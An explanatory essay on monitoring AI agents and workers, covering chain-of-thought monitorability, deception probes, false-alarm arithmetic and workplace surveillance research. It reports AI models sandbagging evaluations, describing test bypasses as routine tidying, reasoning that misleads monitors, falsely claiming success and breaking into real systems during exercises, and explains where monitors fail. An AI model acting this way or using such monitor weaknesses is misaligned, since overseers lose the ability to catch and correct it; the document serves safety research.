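The monitor may also fail, even if the text is readable and honest. It may be too weak to follow what it reads, or may accept a bad justification that the agent has also accepted. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Developers have the most to gain from reading the reasoning in those cases.

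Seeing a model's reasoning as well as its actions helps monitors more with some models than with others. In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the reasoning raised monitors' catch rates by more than 50 percentage points when the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, but by much less when it was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Monitors also caught Claude very often from its actions alone, so there was less room for improvement.

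### Measuring monitorability

Researchers disagree about whether monitoring requires faithful reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that for most practical purposes it does not. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. By this definition, an agent's reasoning can omit most of the computation as long as it includes what the monitor needs, such as the fact that an address belongs to a competitor. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, since one that cannot read French cannot use reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning is faithful.

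This seems right whenever researchers can check the monitor's answers. In deployment they usually cannot, so they must assume that the text will be as informative as it was in testing. Faithfulness tests are still useful for judging that assumption.

To measure monitorability, researchers need to know the correct answer to the question they ask the monitor. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues obtained such answers in three ways, using what they count as 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

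In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the agent's instructions and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, they give the agent a multiple-choice question on cybersecurity, then add to a second version of the prompt that the model will not be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. If the agent's accuracy falls, the added sentence must be the cause, and the monitor should be able to find signs of its influence. In one case the agent wrote, "So choose C to be wrong." The researchers tell the monitor that the agent saw the sentence even when it did not, so the monitor has to rely on the agent's text. The method works only on average, because any single wrong answer might be an honest mistake.

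A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. An agent that gets the right answer must have used one of those theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence of this. An outcome-property test uses tasks in which researchers can independently establish some fact about the result. For example, they give the agent a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the agent's program passes all the checks, the agent must have subverted them, and the researchers see whether the monitor detects this.

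Many of these tests are deliberately unrelated to misbehaviour, because well-behaved models provide few examples of it to study. Guan and colleagues found some evidence that a model's scores on neutral tests correlate with its scores on tests of misbehaviour.

They score each monitor using two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor identifies, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. The score is their product:

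g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which the formula squares. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a monitor must score above 0.25 to do better than chance.

Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because it does not depend on how often a model misbehaves. A common alternative, F1, combines the TPR with the share of warnings that are correct. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of the cheating and 99% of the honest work has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases involve cheating, but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred does. Its g-mean² is 0.98 either way. This makes g-mean² better for comparing models that cheat at different rates, but it does not measure what share of the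 warnings will be correct in everyday use.

In the main experiment, GPT-5 Thinking monitored a range of agents. Monitors shown just the agents' actions did only moderately well. Those shown just the chain of thought did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. Monitors shown the full context generally did best. The researchers judged that most models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

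They also found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's abilities, but it uses more computing power in total. The researchers call this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". In preliminary experiments, they also improved monitoring by asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies.

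OpenAI's models tended to have more monitorable reasoning than the other companies' models in the study. This comparison deserves some caution because it used only the tests without tools, and because OpenAI designed the tests and supplied the monitor. The finding that reasoning is more informative than actions has stronger support, since METR found the same for GPT-5 with its own tests.

### Probes

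A linear probe works on the activations of one layer at one token, a₁ to aₙ, where n is often several thousand. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and compares the total with a threshold τ:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b, with a warning if s > τ.

To train a probe for deception, researchers collect examples of a model being honest and being deceptive, run the model on them, and save the activations with a label for each example. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then adjusts the probe's weights so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. Once the probe is trained, software can compute the score s for every token and average the results over a whole response. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

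Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built probes of this kind for Meta's downloadable model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on two sets of examples, one from a model instructed to be honest or dishonest and the other from simple role-play. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's accuracy index ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across these situations, compared with the median of 0.86 that the National Research Council found for polygraphs on the same measure. When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

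They nevertheless concluded that the probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence. One reason for caution is that the 1% figure refers to conversations unrelated to deception. An honest discussion of fraud might trigger the probe more often.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) later found a more serious gap by testing several lie-detection methods, including some that use activations, on a wider variety of lies from four open models. The methods systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model was lying. A developer would most want a probe to work in those cases, because a monitor that reads only text cannot help with them.

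Many deception probes learn from models that are lying on request, much as emotion-recognition software often learns from actors posing emotions. A probe trained this way may respond to the request, the role-play or the topic of dishonesty, and a model that deceives for some other reason might not produce the same signal. A probe's score is therefore best understood as a measure of how closely the activations resemble those of the deceptive examples in its training set.

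### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what researchers chose in advance to look for, while a tool that translates activations into text can reveal things they didn't think to look for. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described in 2026 consist of two models. One turns an activation, which is a list of numbers, into a description in words. The other tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to capture information that is in the activation, and researchers don't need to label any examples.

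In the case of the design files, such a tool might describe the agent as expecting the recipient to be a competitor, even though the agent's chain of thought mentions only a request for files. The description would be a lead for the security staff to follow up. A description can contain enough correct information to reconstruct the numbers closely and still include invented details, and there is no independent record of what the agent "expected" to check it against.

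Anthropic's interpretability team studies the internal workings of models. Writing for the team in December 2026, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors of models in use on tools of this kind. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be worth running alongside other monitors, where they only have to catch some of what the others miss.

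### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

For now, developers depend heavily on written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The company had tested Astra with the suite that Guan and colleagues developed and three newer environments, using its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor.

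The OpenAI system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol under ordinary conditions, with neither model encouraged to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, and so did a full-context monitor. Most of the decline in the chain-of-thought results came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra reasoned at length, the gap mostly closed.

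In a few environments, the gap did not close. In a set of health questions, for example, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way around the checks as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording is necessarily deliberate concealment, but it gives the monitor less evidence either way.

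The action-only monitor did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only part of the difference reflects a real improvement in Astra. The improvement was on two sets of questions, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another test, Astra was merely worse at hiding a violation, and in two more the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

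Actions also cannot replace reasoning for every purpose. According to OpenAI, a monitor can catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. But if an agent does poor work on a safety evaluation, its actions may look the same whether it is incapable or deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because a model whose reasoning is less revealing may receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

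Other companies report similar trends. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remained legible and informative.

### Solving problems without writing

The argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in text depends on how hard a task has to be. Researchers estimate this by giving a model problems for which they know how long people typically need, and making it answer without writing out its reasoning. The model's time horizon without a chain of thought is the human solving time at which it succeeds on half the problems.

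Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the time horizons of 14 models working without chain-of-thought reasoning, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, using 43 sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

Astra is far above this trend. Before its release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it on mathematics competition problems and measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 8.6 times as long, or about three years' progress at the earlier rate, between two successive models. In December 2026 the institute published a wider set of results, which it summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the updated comparison, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra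 could solve problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before it got beyond about six minutes.

The exact figure is uncertain. The institute warned in September that its estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems during training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a separate analysis, gives a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets of tasks on which Astra's performance no longer varies gives an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra is best at. Even 8 minutes is more than twice the figure for GPT-5.5.

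These results also come mostly from short, self-contained problems. An agent that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics in its activations may not be able to plan a 40-minute intrusion there, because it would have to react to events along the way. The institute did not complete tests of Astra as an agent before the release, and it made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

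The institute examined how readable Astra's reasoning is when it writes any. It found that the reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases, but was generally understandable. Access to the reasoning was sometimes a bigger problem, because outside users receive only summaries, and up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

The original argument still appears to hold for the hardest tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. If it cannot, a plan complicated enough to need written reasoning should still leave traces that a monitor can read. But fewer plans now need written reasoning, and Taylor and colleagues found in the institute's December report that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they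 expected.

Ordinary progress is part of the cause. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that models reason better without text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Better prediction is a central aim of that training, so developers cannot easily improve their models without this side effect. OpenAI's researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

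## False alarms and what a warning proves

When a monitor flags the session in which the agent copied the design files, the security staff learn that something in the session looked like a leak. The probability that the agent was leaking depends on both how good the monitor is and how common leaks are. If leaks are very rare, most warnings will be false even when the monitor is good.

### How many warnings are real

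Let b be the base rate, s the monitor's sensitivity, which is another name for its true positive rate, and f its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags. Among N cases, N × b are real, and the monitor catches N × b × s of them. The other N × (1 − b) are innocent, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. To get the chance that a flagged case is real, we divide the true warnings by all the warnings, and N cancels out:

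P(real | warning) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the share of cases that are real is much smaller than the share of innocent cases a monitor flags, a warning is unlikely to be correct, even if the monitor catches every real case. For example, a monitor that flags 1% of innocent cases will give mostly false warnings whenever fewer than about 1% of cases are real.

The National Research Council used a similar example to show what polygraph screening would do. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research gives any reason to expect. The employer can choose between a threshold that catches most of the spies and one that spares most of the loyal employees.

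| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that limits false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, s is 0.8, b is 0.001 and f is 1,598/9,990, or about 0.16. The formula gives

0.8 × 0.001 / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005,

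so only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. The stricter threshold improves this to about one in 20, but lets eight of the ten spies through. Passing the stricter test also means very little. One employee in 1,000 was a spy before the test, and about one in 1,245 of those who pass it still is. The National Research Council warned that officials who believe too strongly in the polygraph may relax their other precautions.

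An employer can reduce false alarms by testing fewer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the US Energy Department cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. At a false positive rate of 16%, the cut would reduce expected false alarms from about 3,200 to about 360. The share of warnings that are real would rise only if spies were more common among the people still tested, which is plausible if those people hold the most sensitive posts.

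### A million agent sessions

The same calculation works for AI systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer runs one million agent sessions, and in 1 of every 10,000 the agent is trying to do something it knows to be forbidden. The monitor catches 90% of these sessions and flags 1% of the innocent ones, so it is much better than the polygraph in the previous example. It catches 90 of the 100 bad sessions. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones, so the share of warnings that are real is

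90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

If a person spent five minutes on each warning, checking them all would take about 840 hours.

A less accurate monitor can give more reliable warnings if it looks for something more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes and that the detector flagged about 5% of the others. It missed a larger share of its targets than the hypothetical monitor and had five times the false positive rate, but false successes were hundreds of times as common as what the hypothetical monitor was looking for.

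The developer can't make misconduct more common, but it can add a second check. If the second check is just as good as the first and independent of it, it will confirm 81 of the 90 true warnings and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. The share of confirmed warnings that are real is then

81 / (81 + 100) ≈ 45%.

Each warning multiplies the odds of misconduct by 0.90/0.01, or 90. The second check also rejects some true warnings, so 19 of the 100 bad sessions now go undetected instead of 10.

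### Two monitors reading the same text

Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to flag an innocent session that the first monitor flagged than one it didn't. If the second check repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and only 1.6% of the confirmed warnings would be real.

Two monitors that read the same text are rarely independent, because whatever misled the first can also mislead the second. If both are versions of the same language model, they probably also interpret the text in much the same way.

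In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic ran three versions of its cyberattack classifier on the transcripts of three of the incidents. All three versions gave a warning within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an exercise in attacking computers. The three warnings therefore count as one observation about the instructions. A properly isolated exercise with the same instructions would presumably have triggered all three as well.

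Different monitors can also miss the same things. In one of these incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested a monitor on the transcript. The monitor accepted the model's account and flagged only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake.

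A second check is therefore more useful when it relies on different evidence. If one monitor reads the agent's reasoning, another can look only at its actions. For the design files, finding out who owns the address would be better than either monitor. Giving the engineer a second polygraph test would add much less, because if the question frightened her the first time, it probably would again. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different screening methods in a series, but found no serious research on doing so.

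### Warnings from monitors in use

Developers already get far more warnings than people can read. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that its monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of the internal traffic they processed, depending on the monitor. Some of these warnings may be correct, so the figures are not false positive rates. But if nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false positive rates must be close to them.

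*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of them. Other AI models first sort the flagged transcripts, and in April this second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's warnings. It has discarded some useful ones. Twice, a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs and the first stage flagged the deletions, but the second stage did not pass the warnings on to a person.

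Anthropic's monitors also read only a sample of some kinds of traffic, as little as 0.2% for some internal use of agents, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name. Random sampling doesn't make the warnings less reliable, because it removes true and false ones in equal proportion. But a monitor that reads 0.2% of the traffic and catches 90% of the misconduct in that sample catches only about 0.18% of all misconduct.

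A wide search can turn up a lot of harmless material, as Anthropic's did after its security incidents. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but nothing else as serious. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so its warnings were not evidence of what the models intended.

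The technology blog gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's results for auto mode, a feature of the company's coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether the agent may take an action. The first stage of the classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full system wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

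If errors are independent and 0.4% of checked actions are falsely blocked, an agent that takes 25 checked actions in a session has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer team's session transcripts contained a block, though some of those blocks were presumably justified.

The false positive rate also depends on the cases in the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (19.8%) and 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (19.0%), so a block in that test was no evidence that an action was wrong. The test was small and its cases were unusual, but it suggests that a rate measured on ordinary traffic may not hold for difficult cases, where people most need to rely on a warning.

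### Three kinds of false alarm

Every case so far has been either a real problem or innocent. A warning about an inner state can be wrong in three ways.

A warning may indicate a state that was never there, as when a truthful employee fails a polygraph because she is nervous. The commentary on Anthropic's August report says that for almost a year, about 50,000 contractors who rated the answers of the company's models had access to models without the usual filters for dangerous biology. Anthropic later ran a classifier on the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them.

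A monitor may correctly identify what an AI system did but misjudge its inner state. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model to look for cheating, which it defined as breaking a task's rules or going beyond its scope. When AISI asked the evaluated models about their actions, the models often described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, and its label "cheating" does not imply that a model meant to deceive anyone.

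The state may also be real but never lead to action. The engineer might resent her employer and think about selling the designs without ever doing it. Gelman and colleagues cite a figure from the security company DTEX that 15% of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property, so even if her messages prove that she is leaving, she probably won't steal any. Her employer can't replay her last month to see how often she would steal. Whether it would be fair to punish her for something she only thought about is a separate question.

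Researchers can run a model many times from the same point to see how often it behaves the same way. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified the system it was attacking as real and stopped. When researchers ran it again from that moment, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. If a monitor had warned that the model would continue, the warning would have looked like a false alarm, but it would have been right about what the model was likely to do.

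In other cases the monitor correctly identifies a thought whose context makes it innocent. An agent helping to write a thriller may plan a theft in its chain of thought, and one taking part in an authorised security exercise may plan a break-in. An agent may also consider a forbidden option and reject it, as did models quoted by AISI that thought about cheating in their written reasoning but refrained. Answers to the broad questions used in polygraph screening are similarly hard to interpret, and the National Research Council saw no sign that any agency had clear and stable criteria for judging them.

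It is debatable whether a warning about an option the model rejected is an error. In April, Anthropic reported that one of its monitors sometimes failed to flag harmful actions that a model had considered and rejected. Anthropic counted some of these cases as misses because the signal was clear enough that it wanted the monitor to catch them. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn about the model, which might decide differently next time, but if the aim is to stop harmful actions, the model had already rejected them.

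Developers can reduce this kind of false alarm by instructing a monitor to allow activity in certain contexts, but the monitor may then also allow real harm that appears to fit those contexts. Anthropic instructs the auto-mode classifier not to block the intended activities of security exercises. In Anthropic's test on the internal research model's transcript, the classifier would have blocked only 7% of the actions, perhaps because the attack on real systems looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

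### Who pays for a false alarm

The cost of a false alarm determines how many of them are worth accepting. Let P be the chance that a warning is real, C the cost of acting against an innocent party, and H the harm prevented by acting against a guilty one. On these costs alone, acting on the warning is worthwhile if

P × H > (1 − P) × C, or equivalently H / C > (1 − P) / P.

In the hypothetical AI example, the right-hand side is 9,999/90, or about 111. If acting means pausing an agent for five minutes, stopping one serious leak could easily be worth 111 unnecessary pauses. In the polygraph example, the right-hand side is about 200 at the threshold that catches most spies. An employer who dismissed everyone who failed would have to think that removing one spy was worth dismissing about 200 loyal people. Many of those people would also struggle to find similar work if the reason became known.

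A false alarm about a model mostly wastes people's time. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter classifier for evaluations, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the alarm is false, someone has wasted time on it and the task has to start again.

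Frequent warnings can also make people less attentive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who must approve many actions eventually stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 3% of permission requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The gap is consistent with inattention, but plans may also give users more to disagree with.

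Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss true ones. Anthropic's monitors flag flaws in the simulated tasks it trains its models on, such as a way to get a high score by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. Anthropic doesn't say that fatigue was the cause, although it does say the review system was under strain by the spring of 2026. Insider-threat teams face the same risk because they get too many alerts.

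A false alarm has more lasting effects if the developer uses it in training. Penalising a model for innocent reasoning teaches it to avoid that reasoning, and the change carries over to every later session.

A false alarm can have serious consequences for a worker even without a dismissal. The National Research Council warned that security organisations could lose skilled people because of the suspicion that follows a failed polygraph test, and others who leave for fear of failing one. It also advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason for further investigation, never as grounds for a personnel decision.

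The harm from false alarms may also fall unevenly. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 loyal employees belong to a group whose members the test wrongly flags 32% of the time, while it wrongly flags everyone else 16% of the time. The group will receive 320 of the 1,760 false alarms, or 18%, although its members are as honest as their colleagues. A warning about one of them is also only half as strong as evidence, because the test flags innocent members of the group twice as often as other innocent employees.

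False positive rates may differ between groups. The polygraph may wrongly flag truthful members of stigmatised groups more often than other truthful people, although the National Research Council found that little was known about how much this affects results in practice. Emotion-recognition software may misread a face if its training examples included few people of the same race, or if a disability affects how the face moves. A program that scores messages may rate a second-language speaker's blunt message as hostile. An overall false positive rate such as 1% can hide large differences, so an employer would have to measure the rate separately for each group to find them.

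Gelman and colleagues recommend that insider-threat tools use only work-related behaviour and exclude personality traits, protected status and personal activities. This should remove some false alarms, but it would also rule out much of the "Dark Triad" profile that they describe in the same review. Removing protected status from the data does not guarantee equal error rates across groups, because a tool that does not record an employee's first language can still misread the way she writes.

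## How workers react when their thoughts and feelings are inferred

Monitoring also affects people who never set off a warning, because they know or suspect that they are being monitored. Researchers have nearly always studied these reactions in workplaces that monitored conduct, such as typing, calls or time at a desk. Only a few have studied workers whose employers infer their feelings, and they mostly asked workers for their opinions and did not measure their behavior. Most of the evidence below is therefore about monitored conduct, and some of it applies to inner states better than the rest.

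### From suspicion to silence

Suppose the engineer's firm announces that new software will score employees' messages for resentment. The software can change her behaviour only if she thinks it might be running, whether or not it is. Li and Wang (2024), in *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring*, note that the feeling that they might be monitored can affect people even when no monitoring takes place.

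She will then wonder whether the software reads her private chats or deleted drafts, and whether it can recognise a joke. If the firm counted her finished drawings, she would know what it wanted, but she can only guess which phrases raise a resentment score. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, an overview of the research, reports that job attitudes suffer more when monitoring is continuous or unpredictable, and that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish.

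Now she wants to tell a colleague that their new manager is incompetent. Let B be the value of the remark to her, L the loss she would suffer if it got her into trouble, and p the chance of trouble as she sees it. She will keep quiet if

p × L > B.

If losing her job would cost her 1,000 times what the remark is worth, she will censor herself as soon as she puts the chance of losing it above 1 in 1,000. Because that chance is her own estimate, rumours about the software can silence her as effectively as the software itself. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or conduct, such as her remark, because someone may be watching or may punish them.

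Monitoring may also weaken a worker's sense that she acts by her own choice. If she follows the rules because software checks them, she may come to see her good behaviour as the firm's responsibility. Fear would make her more careful about whatever she thinks the software can detect, but she would be less conscientious about everything else. These two effects could cancel out, so an average effect of zero would not show that monitoring leaves behaviour unchanged.

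### Average effects on performance and wellbeing

Two meta-analyses have pooled the results of many studies on monitoring at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples and 233 separate results. The table shows the correlation of monitoring with each outcome. A positive number means the outcome is higher among monitored workers.

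| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | .05 (37 samples) | −.01 (32 samples) |
| Stress | .19 (21 samples) | .11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 (11 samples) | −.10 (16 samples) |
| Misconduct at work | Not included | .09 (11 samples) |

Both stress figures differ reliably from zero, but neither performance figure does. The 2020 figures are preliminary. In 2022, Ravid's team published an expanded analysis of 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and confirmed that monitoring is associated with more stress.

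These effects are small. If monitoring and stress both followed a bell curve, a worker in the more heavily monitored half would have a 54% to 56% chance of also being in the more stressed half. The effects also vary between workplaces. In the 2020 analysis, the estimated effect on satisfaction ranged from −.20 to .16 across the middle 80% of settings, so monitoring seems to raise satisfaction in some workplaces and lower it in others.

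Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of .16 between monitoring and stress in field studies and none in laboratory studies. The laboratory studies can establish what caused a reaction, but they involve little that workers would fear. In one, undergraduates with no job to lose put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. If workers are stressed mainly by what monitoring might lead to, a laboratory would miss most of the effect. Most of the field studies only compared monitored workers with others or asked workers how much monitoring they faced, so they can't establish that monitoring caused the stress. Employers monitor call centres closely, for example, but working in one may be stressful for other reasons.

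Monitoring was more strongly associated with stress and dissatisfaction when the system gave workers feedback. The correlation between monitoring and stress was .27 with feedback and −.02 without it. The correlation with satisfaction was −.31 with feedback and −.10 without it. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. Feedback is meant to help workers, but it also reminds them throughout the day that they are being evaluated.

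The misconduct figure is perhaps the most awkward for employers, because many of them introduce monitoring to prevent misconduct. It comes from only 11 samples, in which workers reported their own or their colleagues' misconduct. It may also reflect employers introducing monitoring because their staff were already misbehaving.

### Monitoring that helps workers

Employers can also monitor workers to train them. In the 2020 analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that workers' attitudes were worse where the employer monitored to appraise performance or prevent losses (−.20), and perhaps also where it gave no reason (−.27). Attitudes were better where the purpose was development (.20), but that figure rests on only three samples, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −.26 to .61. None of the studies of developmental monitoring measured stress, which would be the most important test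 of the claim that monitoring is stressful whatever its purpose.

Some studies also report better results for performance than the averages suggest. *The Invisible Eye?* found, in one of its two field studies of how often employers monitor, that employees handled calls better when they were assessed more often. In a laboratory study of data entry, *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context* (Aiello and Kolb, 1995) found that highly skilled participants keyed more entries when monitored, while less skilled participants keyed fewer.

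Psychologists explain this pattern by social facilitation, the tendency of an audience to strengthen whatever response a person has practised most. This helps with familiar tasks but hinders learning. Kalischko and Riedl list seven studies in which difficult tasks made the effect of monitoring on performance worse. A system that speeds up data entry might therefore slow down an engineer who mostly works on problems she hasn't solved before. Kalischko and Riedl also list five studies in which fully announcing the monitoring reduced its effect on stress, as one would expect if uncertainty causes some of that stress.

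Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China's internet finance industry in two stages between April and June 2024. They first asked employees how much they thought their company monitored them to help them work better, and how much to prevent misconduct. Later they asked about job performance. Both kinds of monitoring were associated with better performance, partly through greater confidence, although the researchers had predicted that monitoring to prevent misconduct would be associated with worse performance.

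The result is a reason not to assume that workers resent every check on misconduct. It is weaker evidence that monitoring makes them work better, because employees rated their own performance, on statements such as "My work efficiency is very high". People who are content with their employer may rate both its monitoring and their own work generously. The survey also had no unmonitored group for comparison.

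### Rule-breaking under surveillance

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, tested whether monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those who were monitored were substantially more likely than those who weren't to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

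Employers might monitor workers in response to such behaviour, so the researchers then ran an experiment with 200 other US employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance. That half was more likely to cheat, and more likely to say that the authority overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker when the administrator treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

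Unlike the survey, the experiment shows that announcing surveillance can cause cheating, though not that it usually does. Participants were not risking their jobs, and monitoring can deter people when a penalty follows quickly. Thiel and colleagues cite research in which monitoring reduced theft by restaurant workers. The loss of responsibility is a plausible explanation for the cheating, but people who have just cheated also have a motive to say that someone else was in charge.

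### Hiding better ways of working

Workers sometimes hide things that would benefit their employer. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a Chinese factory that was then the world's second largest producer of mobile phones. Its floor was open, with clear lines of sight and hats coloured by rank, so that managers could see problems and spread good ideas.

Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers for a month. Their colleagues soon taught them faster ways of doing the job, and told them not to use these methods when a manager came by. One student judged that a shortcut for applying barcode stickers was at least four times as fast as the official method. The coloured hats helped the workers see managers coming. Output fell when managers were watching, because everyone switched to the slower official procedures.

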